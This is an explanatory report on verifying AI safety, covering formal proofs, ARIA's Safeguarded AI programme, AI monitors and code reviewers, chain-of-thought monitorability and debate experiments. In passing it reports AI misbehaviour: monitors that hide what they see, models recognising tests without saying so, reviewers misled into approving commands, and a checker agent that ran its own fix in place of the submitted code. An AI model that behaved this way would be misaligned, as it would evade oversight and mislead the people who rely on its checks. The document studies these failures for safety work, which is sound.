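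Developers can specify a substitute for harm that is easier to measure, such as complaints from users. The two may rise and fall together in ordinary conditions, but an AI that tries hard to reduce complaints might do so without reducing harm, for example by flattering people or making it difficult to complain. The better an AI is at planning, the more accurate the substitute has to be. A specification learned from human behaviour can also be wrong, because different goals can explain the same behaviour equally well, even with unlimited data.

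It can be easier to specify safety for a whole system than for one of its parts. "The car doesn't hit anyone" can be specified in terms of positions and speeds, but "the camera software recognises pedestrians" can't be fully specified, because nobody can define mathematically what every image of a pedestrian looks like. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest rules that are stricter than necessary, such as giving an AI no incentive to influence the outside world. Such a rule avoids the need to define harm, but it may forbid much of what people want the AI to do.

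### Required and permitted behaviour

A system that refuses every request may never break a safety rule. It is the counterpart of the program that "sorts" every list by returning an empty one. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, deals with this by placing two bounds on behaviour, an idea that he and Robert Kurshan had used to design communication protocols at Bell Labs. If a behaviour is a sequence of events, the bounds are:

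*required behaviours ⊆ possible behaviours ⊆ permitted behaviours*

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on its left is also in the set on its right. The system must be able to do everything in the set of required behaviour, and must never do anything outside the set of permitted behaviour.

For an assistant that can pay bills, the permitted behaviours (the upper bound) might exclude any payment without the owner's approval, and the required behaviours (the lower bound) might include paying an approved bill. An assistant that refuses every task meets the upper bound, since it never makes an unapproved payment, but fails the lower one. If it instead paid every bill it received, it would meet the lower bound but fail the upper one, because it would also pay bills the owner hadn't approved.

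The bounds apply to the whole system, not just the AI model. Gopinath notes that the same response may be harmless as advice but have serious consequences if it starts a payment directly, so a system that met a bound can violate it once the model is given access to a bank account.

The lower bound only requires that a behaviour be possible, so an assistant that sometimes pays an approved bill and sometimes never pays it would pass. To rule that out, the specification must also require that the assistant eventually acts, and include assumptions about things the assistant can't control, such as whether the bank's computers are working.

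Gopinath also proves in Lean that when components meet certain local conditions, the whole system stays within its permitted behaviour. The proof doesn't establish the lower bound for any particular application, so the designer has to show that the system can carry out each required behaviour. Someone would also have to prove that the running system matches the mathematical one.

A proof could show that an AI system stays within its bounds, but not where those bounds should be or whether they are fair. If a medical chatbot may not discuss doses, it can't give a dangerous one, but it also can't help a nurse who needs the answer quickly. Choosing between those risks is, in Gopinath's words, "a human and institutional responsibility". Dalrymple and colleagues likewise say that society should ideally decide how much risk to accept through collective deliberation.

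### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that about a million programmers use to test software, and he supports formal verification as one method among several. But he objects that guaranteed safe AI doesn't solve the problem, saying "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone who doubted that an AI was safe now has to be convinced that the world model is accurate, which may be just as hard. He would rather researchers spent the time listing specific threats and asking directly whether each is a problem.

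Hatfield-Dodds's main example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines that make DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. He says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in biology, since scientists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic depends on the state of human cells, which researchers have to learn from data because they can't deduce it from physical laws.

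Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, which may be wrong. A world model makes those beliefs explicit, so people can examine them. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers testing, because a test also assumes that real use will resemble the trials. But the reply only shows that the other approaches have the same weakness. It gives no reason to think that a sufficiently accurate model can be built.

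They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then the world must be predictable enough to model. This is less convincing, because the AI's knowledge may be in a network that nobody can read, which would make it a world model of the weakest kind. An attacker also needs to predict the results of only one successful plan, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might try.

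Tegmark and Omohundro propose designing AI systems so that people can verify them, since no method can verify every possible program. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, engineers would replace neural networks, or important parts of them, with ordinary software that has been formally verified. An AI could write this software directly, or researchers could extract what a network has learned and turn it into code. Engineers would also build larger systems from simple, formally verified hardware, because attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of their chips.

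Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such systems could compete. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but he expects machine learning to stay ahead at what it does best, so people will keep using neural networks and will still have to deal with their risks. He also doesn't think that building AI only as a tool that answers questions would help, because someone could turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and automatically carrying out the answer.

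Much of the disagreement disappears if the claims are narrower. Proving that a machine can't make DNA that would harm a human is far beyond current science. But the claim that it can't make any sequence on a specific list of known pathogens is about comparing strings of letters, so a proof would look much like the proofs about sorting. Dalrymple and colleagues include machines with this narrower guarantee among their near-term goals, along with computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and AI chips that work only in certain places. The narrower claim gives less protection, because the list won't include a pathogen that nobody has seen before, but a manufacturer could plausibly prove it.

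Even a narrow proof is about a design, so a buyer also has to know that the machine they receive matches that design. This is harder to know when people use an AI over the internet, because they can't see which system is answering. In *Safeguarded AI*, a research plan from May 2026, Ammann lists among the unsolved problems how to give someone who receives a proof good reason to believe that it is about the system in question.

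The more modest case for formal verification is that proofs can be one layer of protection among several. Proofs could secure the software around an AI even if nobody can prove anything useful about the AI itself. An AI that tries to escape from its computer or break into a power station would then find fewer weaknesses to exploit. These proofs would not require a definition of harm or predictions of what people will do. The AI could still try other routes, such as persuading an employee to help or measuring signals that the hardware gives off, so developers would still need other defences. A small verified monitor can also restrict what an AI does, as a later section describes.

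Some evidence supports this approach. Ammann reports that in an American military research programme, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles, among them a helicopter that carries a crew. The proofs covered only the software and did not establish that the helicopter would land safely.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The British government has tested the larger ambition through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research. The programme has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, and David Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show AI working in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that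 verifies what it does.

The agency has since dropped much of that plan. In November 2025 it cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without the agency's help. ARIA later cancelled a second round of funding for uses in physical industries. The plan had assumed that companies might not make the riskiest AI openly available, and ARIA says that rapid progress proved this wrong. Safeguards offer less protection when people can also get the same AI without them.

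Nora Ammann, who took over as director, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from the cancelled competition into tools that help AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. Its first application is cybersecurity. As of late 2026, ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure. Their targets include both systems that contain AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a further call that offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, with a deadline of 31 October 2026.

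The programme now puts most of its effort into using AI to prove that other systems are secure, which is much closer to the modest case than to a proof that an AI will behave safely. The agency gave the speed of AI progress and the lack of international agreement as its reasons for the change. It did not conclude that accurate world models are impossible, and some of the original work continues. One team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate.

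The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions. The programme is building tools to help people examine these. She also writes that how much AI agents can help still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are.

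## Why developers favour AI checkers, and how good the reasons are

Nobody can yet prove that a large AI model will behave safely, so developers mostly use other AI systems to check what their models do. The idea is older than today's chatbots. *Keeping AI Legal* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016) divided AI programs into operational programs, which do a job such as driving a car or approving loans, and oversight programs, or "AI Guardians", which watch the operational ones and keep them within the law.

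### AI Guardians

Etzioni and Etzioni gave several reasons why people can't check AI programs unaided. Operational programs make many decisions with no person involved, and even an expert can't trace how they reached one. They also keep learning after release, so they may drift from their programmers' guidelines, and they change too fast for anyone to follow. A self-driving car might learn that other drivers often break the speed limit and start to break it too, so testing the car once before release isn't enough. A guardian program could compare the car's speed with the limit at every moment without getting tired.

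In a harder example, a bank tells its software supplier not to use race, or a stand-in for race such as a zip code, in loan decisions. The program still turns down Black applicants with credit scores as good as those of white applicants it accepts. A court would want to know whether the programmers built this in or the program learned it from data. According to Etzioni and Etzioni, no human expert could tell by reading the program, so the court would need an "interrogator" AI.

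These reasons show that people need automatic help, but they don't show that the help has to be a trained model or that its answers would be right. Checking a car's speed means comparing two numbers, which ordinary software can do. The court's question does seem to need something like an AI checker, but the checker would have to examine the same opaque program as the human expert, and the article doesn't explain how it would understand the program any better.

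Etzioni and Etzioni also claimed that guardians need only a tiny fraction of the time and resources that human inspectors need, and that guardians have no motives or interests of their own. The first claim has held up well, but the second is doubtful now that the checkers are large trained models. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), who set out Google DeepMind's plans in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, warn that an AI monitor may itself be misaligned, meaning that it knowingly acts against its developer's intent, and may choose not to report what it sees.

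A companion article by Etzioni and Etzioni, *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), argues that a guardian doesn't have to be more intelligent than the system it guards, only capable enough that the system can't outwit it. They compare the guardian to a circuit breaker, which is far simpler than a home's wiring and appliances but quite reliable.

A circuit breaker can be simple because it responds to one measurable quantity, the current, which can't be disguised. No similar measurement detects bad advice or a subtle flaw in a program. The comparison therefore suits a small program that enforces a fixed limit better than an AI checker, which has to understand what it reads. *Keeping AI Legal* itself says that guardians will have to become smarter as the programs they oversee improve, whereas a circuit breaker doesn't need replacing when the appliances on its circuit become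 more sophisticated.

Etzioni and Etzioni admit that they "have no new answer" to the old question of who will guard the guardians. They recommend an off-switch on every system, including the guardians, so that people keep ultimate control. But people will only use the switch if they notice that something is wrong, and they rely on the guardians to detect that.

### The laboratories' reasons

The companies that build the most capable models have since added their own reasons. Shah and colleagues expect AI systems to surpass people at many tasks, and they ask how people could then supervise them. Someone watching AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, can't easily tell whether a surprising move is good. They propose "amplified oversight", which uses AI to help people judge AI. The goal is feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all the AI's reasons for an output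 and had unlimited time to reflect. For example, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge.

OpenAI planned to go further and have AI do much of the research on alignment, which is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In *Our approach to alignment research*, OpenAI expected human researchers to spend more of their time reviewing AI's work. It said that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it", especially when AI helps with the evaluation.

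Between them, the laboratories' documents give five main reasons for using AI checkers:

- The amount of AI checking can grow with the amount of AI output, while human checking can't keep up.
- AI checkers work on tasks that have no formal specification.
- They fit the way developers already train and run their models.
- Judging work is often easier than producing it.
- AI checkers improve as AI models improve.

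The first three reasons concern whether developers can get a check at all and how much it costs. Only the last two directly concern whether the check is likely to be right.

### Cost and availability

The difference in scale is clearest in programming. The seL4 team verified three to four lines of code per working day, even counting only the work specific to that system. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI's automatic code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) a day from outside the company. The reviewer also checks every pull request inside OpenAI. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz says that people's ability to verify code has to grow as fast as AI's ability to produce it.

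AI agents that act on a computer create a similar problem. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks its access to the internet. It has to ask the user before doing anything the sandbox doesn't allow. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that these requests frustrated users so much that some turned off the restrictions altogether. Others approved requests they didn't understand, or wrote rules that approved whole classes of commands in advance, such as everything that begins with "python".

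OpenAI now lets a second AI agent decide on these requests. In a typical sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox, and the second agent reviews the other 720. It approves 713 and rejects seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stops to ask the user after the other three, so the user gets three requests instead of 720. By April 2026 this mode accounted for most use of the Codex desktop program within OpenAI.

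This is a good argument for the AI checker, because the realistic alternative was often a person who clicked "approve" without reading, or no check at all. How far an approval can be trusted depends on the error rates. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, so if all those requests were harmless, it wrongly rejects about 0.9% of harmless requests. It missed 9.7% of artificial test cases where an agent went too far, for example by deleting data irreversibly. If one request in 1,000 should be stopped, then at these rates the reviewer would wrongly reject about 900 of 100,000 requests and let through about 10 of the 100 harmful ones. Without any check all 100 would go through, so the reviewer is well worth having, but whether 10 is acceptable depends on what those actions do.

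Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and OpenAI doesn't expect such a system ever to give firm guarantees. A model that was hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent. It could also do damage inside the sandbox, because the reviewer sees only requests to leave it.

The need to keep users happy can also make a pass less informative. In their work on code review, Trębacz and colleagues found that programmers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, so they deliberately accepted more missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. They describe the value of a comment as:

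*P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm*

Suppose that catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 50% chance of being correct then saves an average of 30 − 5 − 10 = 15 minutes, so the AI reviewer should post it. At 25%, the average is 15 − 5 − 15 = −5 minutes, so the reviewer should withhold it. The break-even chance is about 31%, but it falls to about 0.4% if catching the bug would save 100 hours. Someone who receives a clean review and doesn't know how the developer set this threshold can't tell whether the reviewer found no suspected bugs or withheld some.

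OpenAI makes the opposite trade-off in the automatic checks it uses in training, where catching as many errors as possible matters more than avoiding false alarms. A miss rate measured in one setting therefore may not apply in the other.

The argument that AI checkers fit existing methods is largely about timing. Shah and colleagues think that very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they favour measures that developers can quickly add to current training. They accept that other approaches might give stronger theoretical guarantees, but doubt that these will be ready in time, and they list formal methods among the research that may prove useful later. This is a sensible reason to choose an available check over one that doesn't exist yet, but it doesn't show that the available check is good enough for the most dangerous uses. A developer who accepts the argument might equally conclude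 that those uses should wait.

The lack of a formal specification is a more lasting reason. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, but it can't take account of what the user asked for. Deleting a folder may be a disaster in one conversation and what the user requested in another. OpenAI's reviewer reads the conversation and can usually tell these cases apart. Trębacz and colleagues say that, compared with traditional security systems, it "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". On questions like this, an AI checker may well make fewer mistakes than any rule someone could write, even though nobody can prove anything about its answers.

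Developers now depend heavily on such checkers. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors, often built from a developer's own models, as the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally. Outsiders know little about how well this works. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish figures on how well they oversee their agents' actions. The company also plans to let independent evaluators work inside it and check its own figures.

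### Is judging easier than producing?

The claim is clearly true of some tasks. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking the answer, 83 and 97, takes one multiplication. Shah and colleagues draw an analogy with NP, the large class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly even if finding them is slow. They add that some problems are harder than those in NP, and that some AI behaviour may likewise be too difficult for people to evaluate.

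Whether an answer is easier to check than to find depends on the claim. Suppose a courier company wants a round trip through 20 towns that is under 500 kilometres long. Anyone can check a proposed route by adding up the distances. If the company wants the shortest possible route, adding up the distances is not enough, because the claim is also about all the other routes, of which there are about 61 quadrillion. Some methods can rule out most of these in large groups, but confirming that a route is the shortest may still take as much work as finding it.

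A pass from an AI checker is usually meant to cover every possibility. For a program, that means no input will break it, whereas a rejection needs only one input that does. Trębacz and colleagues argue that writing a correct code change often requires a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong usually takes a few well-aimed guesses and tests. This is a good reason to expect AI checkers to find many faults with little effort, but a much weaker reason to trust them when they find none.

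Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes a legal contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check whether the contract does what their clients wanted. A second AI could point to a few lines that contain a flaw, and a lawyer could quickly judge whether the flaw was real. This works well for a mistake in a particular clause, but less well if the contract leaves out a clause the clients needed, because there is no line to point to. The specification that let a program "sort" every list by returning an empty one also left out a necessary requirement.

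OpenAI has tested the claim on real code. Trębacz and colleagues collected bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then measured how many a newer reviewer caught with different amounts of computation. The newer reviewer caught a large share of the serious bugs using a small fraction of the computation that went into writing the code. More computation mostly reduced false alarms.

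The result supports the claim that AI can find bugs with less computation than it needs to write correct code, but it doesn't show what share of bugs AI reviewers miss. The test included only bugs that an AI reviewer had already found, so it left out any that such reviewers always overlook. When the reviewer had less computation, its performance also fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. Developers most need to check AI-written code, so results from human-written code may be too optimistic.

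Other figures from OpenAI are similar. The reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and programmers change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for comments on human work. OpenAI has also seen fewer cases where accepted code needed a later bug fix. This drop is better evidence about missed bugs than the share of comments programmers act on, though other improvements over the same period may have contributed to it.

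Alignment research is a more contested case. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a defence of OpenAI's plan, describes the goal as modest because the company only has to align a system that can make more progress on alignment than people can. People would then have to judge whether that progress was real. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* replies that evaluating this research may be easier than producing it but still difficult at present. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that some kinds are easier to evaluate than others. If an AI proposes a training method that makes today's models lie less often, other researchers can repeat the experiment. If the AI argues that the method will still work on a far more capable model, they have no such model to test, and may find it hard to tell whether the argument is sound or merely persuasive.

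Sometimes producing the work is easier than stating what would count as success. In the study of programming contests by Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-5.3 Codex usually wrote a correct program even when its specification was faulty. An AI judge doesn't have to write a formal specification, but it still needs some idea of what the program should do. When the same model judged specifications, it passed about a quarter of the faulty ones.

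An AI may also be unable to explain a correct judgement. Shah and colleagues note that a system can learn from statistical patterns in a large dataset and have no short reason to give. A doctor who receives an accurate but unexplained diagnosis from such a system has no argument to check, so the doctor has to look at how often the system has been right before, order another test, or wait to see what happens to the patient. When a system does give an explanation, people may defer to it just because it sounds convincing, which Shah and colleagues warn could remove the benefit of involving a person. The next section describes experiments on whether critiques and debate help.

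### Do checkers improve as models improve?

Better models tend to make better checkers. In OpenAI's tests of the reviewer for agent actions, more powerful models were better at spotting risks and working out what the user wanted. In the tests of claimcheck, stronger judges also needed less help to compare a request with a specification.

But the systems under review improve as well, and their remaining mistakes may be subtler. The miss rate depends on the checker's ability relative to the difficulty of those mistakes, so it could rise even while the checker gets better. Because OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks, Trębacz and colleagues expect the two to improve together. They watch for signs that the reviewer is losing its advantage, or that the model is learning to get past its own checks. They cannot measure either directly, so they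 compare how often the reviewer makes useful comments on AI-written and human-written code. So far they see no meaningful decline.

A checker also needs evidence to work from, and newer models may provide less of it. Most monitors read an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested how well such monitoring works on new models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent are weakening, some of them faster than the institute expected. Meanwhile, this kind of monitoring has become routine, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

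One cause is that models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads only text could therefore catch less even as it becomes more intelligent.

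Developers have responded by looking inside the models. As a language model works, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which people can't read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates them into English using two copies of the model. The first turns a set of activations into a written description. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

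Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods. Detecting such cases could be very useful to someone who relies on tests, because a system that recognises tests can pass any number of them without being safe.

The translations may still be wrong. Training rewards a description for helping to reconstruct the numbers, and doesn't directly reward it for being true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless found that the descriptions read plausibly and became more informative during training. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

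### A checker without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal, has suggested a different answer to the worry that a checker might have aims of its own. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world but not pursue goals in it. One part would come up with theories that could explain the available data. Another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty.

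Such a system could serve as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent. Before the agent acted, the guardrail would estimate how likely the action was to cause harm, and apply a rule such as:

*block the action if P(harm, given the action and the situation) is above a set limit*

A checker without goals would have no reason to hide another system's misbehaviour, so the design would remove one of the main objections to AI Guardians if it worked. Someone would still have to show that the training had produced such a checker. Its estimates would also have to be accurate, and an honest checker can be mistaken. By the 3/*n* rule, confirming from past cases alone that approved actions stay below a limit of one in a million would take about three million independent cases without a failure. "Harm" is as vague in the formula as in the safety specifications of the last section, although a guardrail that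 can reason about ordinary language doesn't need a formal definition to produce an estimate.

### What cheaper proofs change

The effort needed to write proofs used to be a strong argument for AI checkers, but that argument is weakening. The compression library and con-leche, which AI systems wrote and verified in 2026, differ too much from seL4 for a fair comparison of effort, but they show that verified software no longer requires years of expert labour. Developers who already have a precise specification that matches their intent now have less reason to accept an AI's opinion that a program meets that specification.

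Formal proofs also justify the claim that judging is easier than producing. A checker normally has nothing short to check when a statement covers every input, but a formal proof breaks the statement into small steps that a kernel can confirm. Con-leche needed only minutes to check the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Checking such a proof is far easier than producing it, and a pass is strong evidence whoever wrote the proof.

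None of this makes it easier to find out what people want. Even if an AI can produce a proof overnight, a person still has to decide whether the specification captures what people want. As AI writes more proofs, it will also write more of the specifications, and people will have time to read only some of them. Developers will probably ask AI checkers to compare the rest with the original requests, as claimcheck does. Proofs would then replace AI checkers for verifying that outputs meet their specifications, but AI checkers would have more specifications to compare with requests.

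OpenAI's sandbox shows where the line between formal verification and AI checking may fall. The rule that an agent can't change files outside a certain folder is precise, and if proofs were easy enough to produce, someone might verify the software that enforces it. The second agent never sees what happens inside the sandbox, so it depends on that software working. Easier proofs don't help to determine whether a particular user would want the agent to make an exception, because that depends on the user's intent.

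## Building an AI checker and measuring its errors

When no formal specification covers a piece of work, someone who wants a machine to check it has to build an AI checker. That takes seven steps:

1. State the question the checker must answer.
2. Decide what the checker may see.
3. Choose the model.
4. Require evidence for each verdict.
5. Measure how often the checker passes bad work and rejects good work.
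6. Set the threshold for a pass.
7. Have people review a sample of the results.

### Question, access and model

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes an AI checker for code. Claude models reviewed 90 patches, or changes to existing code, that AI agents had written to fix reported problems in Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The models were told to reject a patch only if it left a requirement unmet or had a functional defect that mattered. They could comment on style or speed, but not reject a patch for either. With a vaguer question, such as "is this patch good?", each model would have had to decide how to weigh style against correctness, and nobody could have said afterwards which verdicts were wrong.

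The reviewer could read the problem report and the code, and write and run its own tests. It had no access to the internet, the official fix, the researchers' scoring tests, or anything the patch's author had written about its work. It therefore could not look up the answer or rely on the author's claims about the patch.

The researchers couldn't hide what the model had learned in training. When given only the problem reports, Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 67% of the lines that the official fixes changed and the reports didn't contain. The model accepted 71% of wrong patches in reviews where its memory of the fix seemed decisive, and 46% in the others. Harder patches might explain the difference, but a checker that remembers one right answer may be judging whether the work looks familiar.

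Developers can also set a model's effort level, which controls how much work it does. Opus accepted 37 of the 55 wrong patches at low effort, 26 at medium effort and 25 at high effort. It rejected two of the 35 correct patches at every level. At high effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 28 wrong patches and rejected four correct ones, and it cost less than a cent per review. Opus cost over four cents per review even at low effort, where it caught fewer wrong patches than Haiku.

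### A single judge

In the simplest design, one model, the judge, receives the question and the work, reasons about them, and returns a verdict. Under a proof-grading prompt in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), the judge must give a score from 0 to 7, explain the score step by step, and list specific errors. The list must be empty if the score is 7. A person can check the listed errors after a rejection, but a pass lists none, so confidence in it has to come from the judge's measured error rates.

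An AI checker can reject more correct code when it is asked for evidence as well as a verdict. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six models judge short Python and Java programs, first giving only a verdict, then adding an explanation and a proposed fix. The second request raised the share of correct programs rejected from 3.7% to 5.9% and barely changed the share of buggy programs accepted, from 1.0% to 0.8%, but 93% of the fixes for buggy programs passed the task's tests. If one program in ten is buggy, about a third of the programs rejected under the second request would be correct, so a developer should check the reported fault before acting on it.

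The evidence a checker relies on must also be about the work under review. Farrag had a coding agent review 300 programs and let it run them. The agent ran commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of those it first replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only the fix. The results showed whether the fix worked but gave no information about the submitted program.

### A critic and a judge

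In a second design, one model, the critic, looks for faults and another judges them. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this design for mathematics that is too hard for people to check in full. The critic must support a specific claim, for example with a counterexample or by pointing to a step that doesn't follow. It may also object that the question is ambiguous, or that the answer leaves out too much for anyone to check. The critic and the model that wrote the answer can then argue about the claim. Finally, a panel of AI judges votes on that claim alone, and people decide if the vote isn't unanimous.

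Judging such a narrow claim doesn't require a strong model. When the researchers replaced human adjudicators with GPT-3.5, the weakest solver of the eight models they tested, the models' rankings hardly changed.

An answer that survives this process may still be wrong. Marro and colleagues looked at 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question. According to GPT-5.4, the two answers contradicted each other in 160 pairs, so at least one answer in each of those pairs must have been wrong even though no critic had shown it. Contradictions were rare between the strongest models. That could mean those models were nearly always right, or that they made the same mistakes, which wouldn't show up as contradictions.

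### The idea behind debate

In debate, one AI proposes an answer and defends it, another looks for reasons to reject it, and each may reply to the other. A judge, which may be weaker than both, then decides. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, in the hope that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. An honest debater can point to the weakest step in a false argument, and the judge has to check only that step.

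"AI safety via debate" supports its proposal with a result from complexity theory. A judge with limited time who reads a single argument can settle problems in NP, where a right answer has a short proof. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, the claim that White can force a win in a board game of limited length means that White has a move such that, for every reply by Black, White has another move, and so on until White wins. There are too many possibilities to read out, but if one debater plays White's best moves and the other plays Black's, the judge only has to see who wins that one game.

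Real debaters don't play perfectly, and an honest one might need an impossible amount of computation to find the right moves. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed forms of debate in which an honest debater needs only a feasible amount, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. Their 2025 follow-up deals with arguments that contain an error nobody can easily locate.

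Experiments have been less encouraging. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate helped judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. The advantage shrank when judges could read the text too, so some of it probably came from debaters quoting the right passage. A checker can usually see the work it judges, so the results for judges who could read the text matter more here.

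### The May 2026 debate study

Elasky and colleagues tested that case. Their judges were given the whole problem and a proposed answer, and had to classify the answer as correct or incorrect. One set of tasks was 976 programming-contest problems, for which hidden tests determined which programs were correct. The other was the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver works out a rule from example grids and uses it to produce the exact output grid for a new input grid.

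In each of five pairings, one model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker model judged. The critic could agree with the proposer. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which the proposer defends its answer without opposition. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct answers and wrong ones.

Compared with consultancy, debate raised this score by 14.0 points when Qwen3.5-35B judged Qwen3.5-122B on code, by 14.0 when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro on puzzles, and by 15.7 when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6 on puzzles. Debate made no clear difference in the other two pairings, both on code, where the score changed by +1.4 points when gpt-oss-20B judged gpt-oss-120B and by −0.2 when Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3.5-35B.

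Someone who has to rely on a pass needs the judges' miss rates, which the study doesn't list directly. It reports wrongly accepted answers as a share of all verdicts. For Gemini in debate that share is 8.3%, but only 37.5% of the proposer's answers were wrong in the first place, so the judge accepted 8.3/37.5, or 22%, of the wrong ones. The same division gives these miss rates:

| Judge | Answer alone | With proposer's defence | With critic's first statement | Full debate |
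|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 36% | about 49% | 24% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 40% | 70% | 49% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 64% | 61% | 30% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 40% | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32% | about 38% | 32% | 43% |

(The figures marked "about" come from runs where the set of problems or the proposer's answers differed somewhat.)

Even the best of these judges accepted more than a fifth of the wrong answers. Opus 4.5 accepted fewer wrong answers without a critic than with one, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers without a critic, compared with only about 1% in debate. A pass from Opus was therefore weak evidence in both setups, multiplying the odds that an answer was correct by about 1.6 without the critic and 2.1 with full debate.

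The proposer's defence made both puzzle judges more willing to accept answers of every kind. A second independent consultant didn't help either. On code, it made no clear difference to one judge and made the other worse. Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three pairings where debate helped, adding the rebuttals changed 1% to 6% of verdicts and brought no clear gain. For the Qwen3.5-35B judge, stopping after the critic's first statement cut the cost from about six cents per problem to two.

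Some of the measured gain came from a poor baseline. When the researchers gave Qwen3.5-35B simpler instructions, its judgments without a critic improved, and the advantage of debate fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Using the larger Qwen model as the judge instead reduced the advantage to 3.3 points, and making both changes reduced it to 1.9, which was not statistically significant. Scores with a critic stayed almost the same, so using a stronger judge may provide most of the benefit without a debate.

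### Verdicts that repeat a claim

Elasky and colleagues also had Claude Opus read a sample of transcripts and record whether the judge had done its own work, for example by tracing the program on an input, or had only restated what a debater said. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judges did their own work for 91% to 100% of their correct verdicts in full debate. The gpt-oss judge did so for 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy but only 31% in debate. For Qwen3-4B, the share fell from 67% to 53%. When a critic was present, these two judges more often summarised its statement instead of doing their own work.

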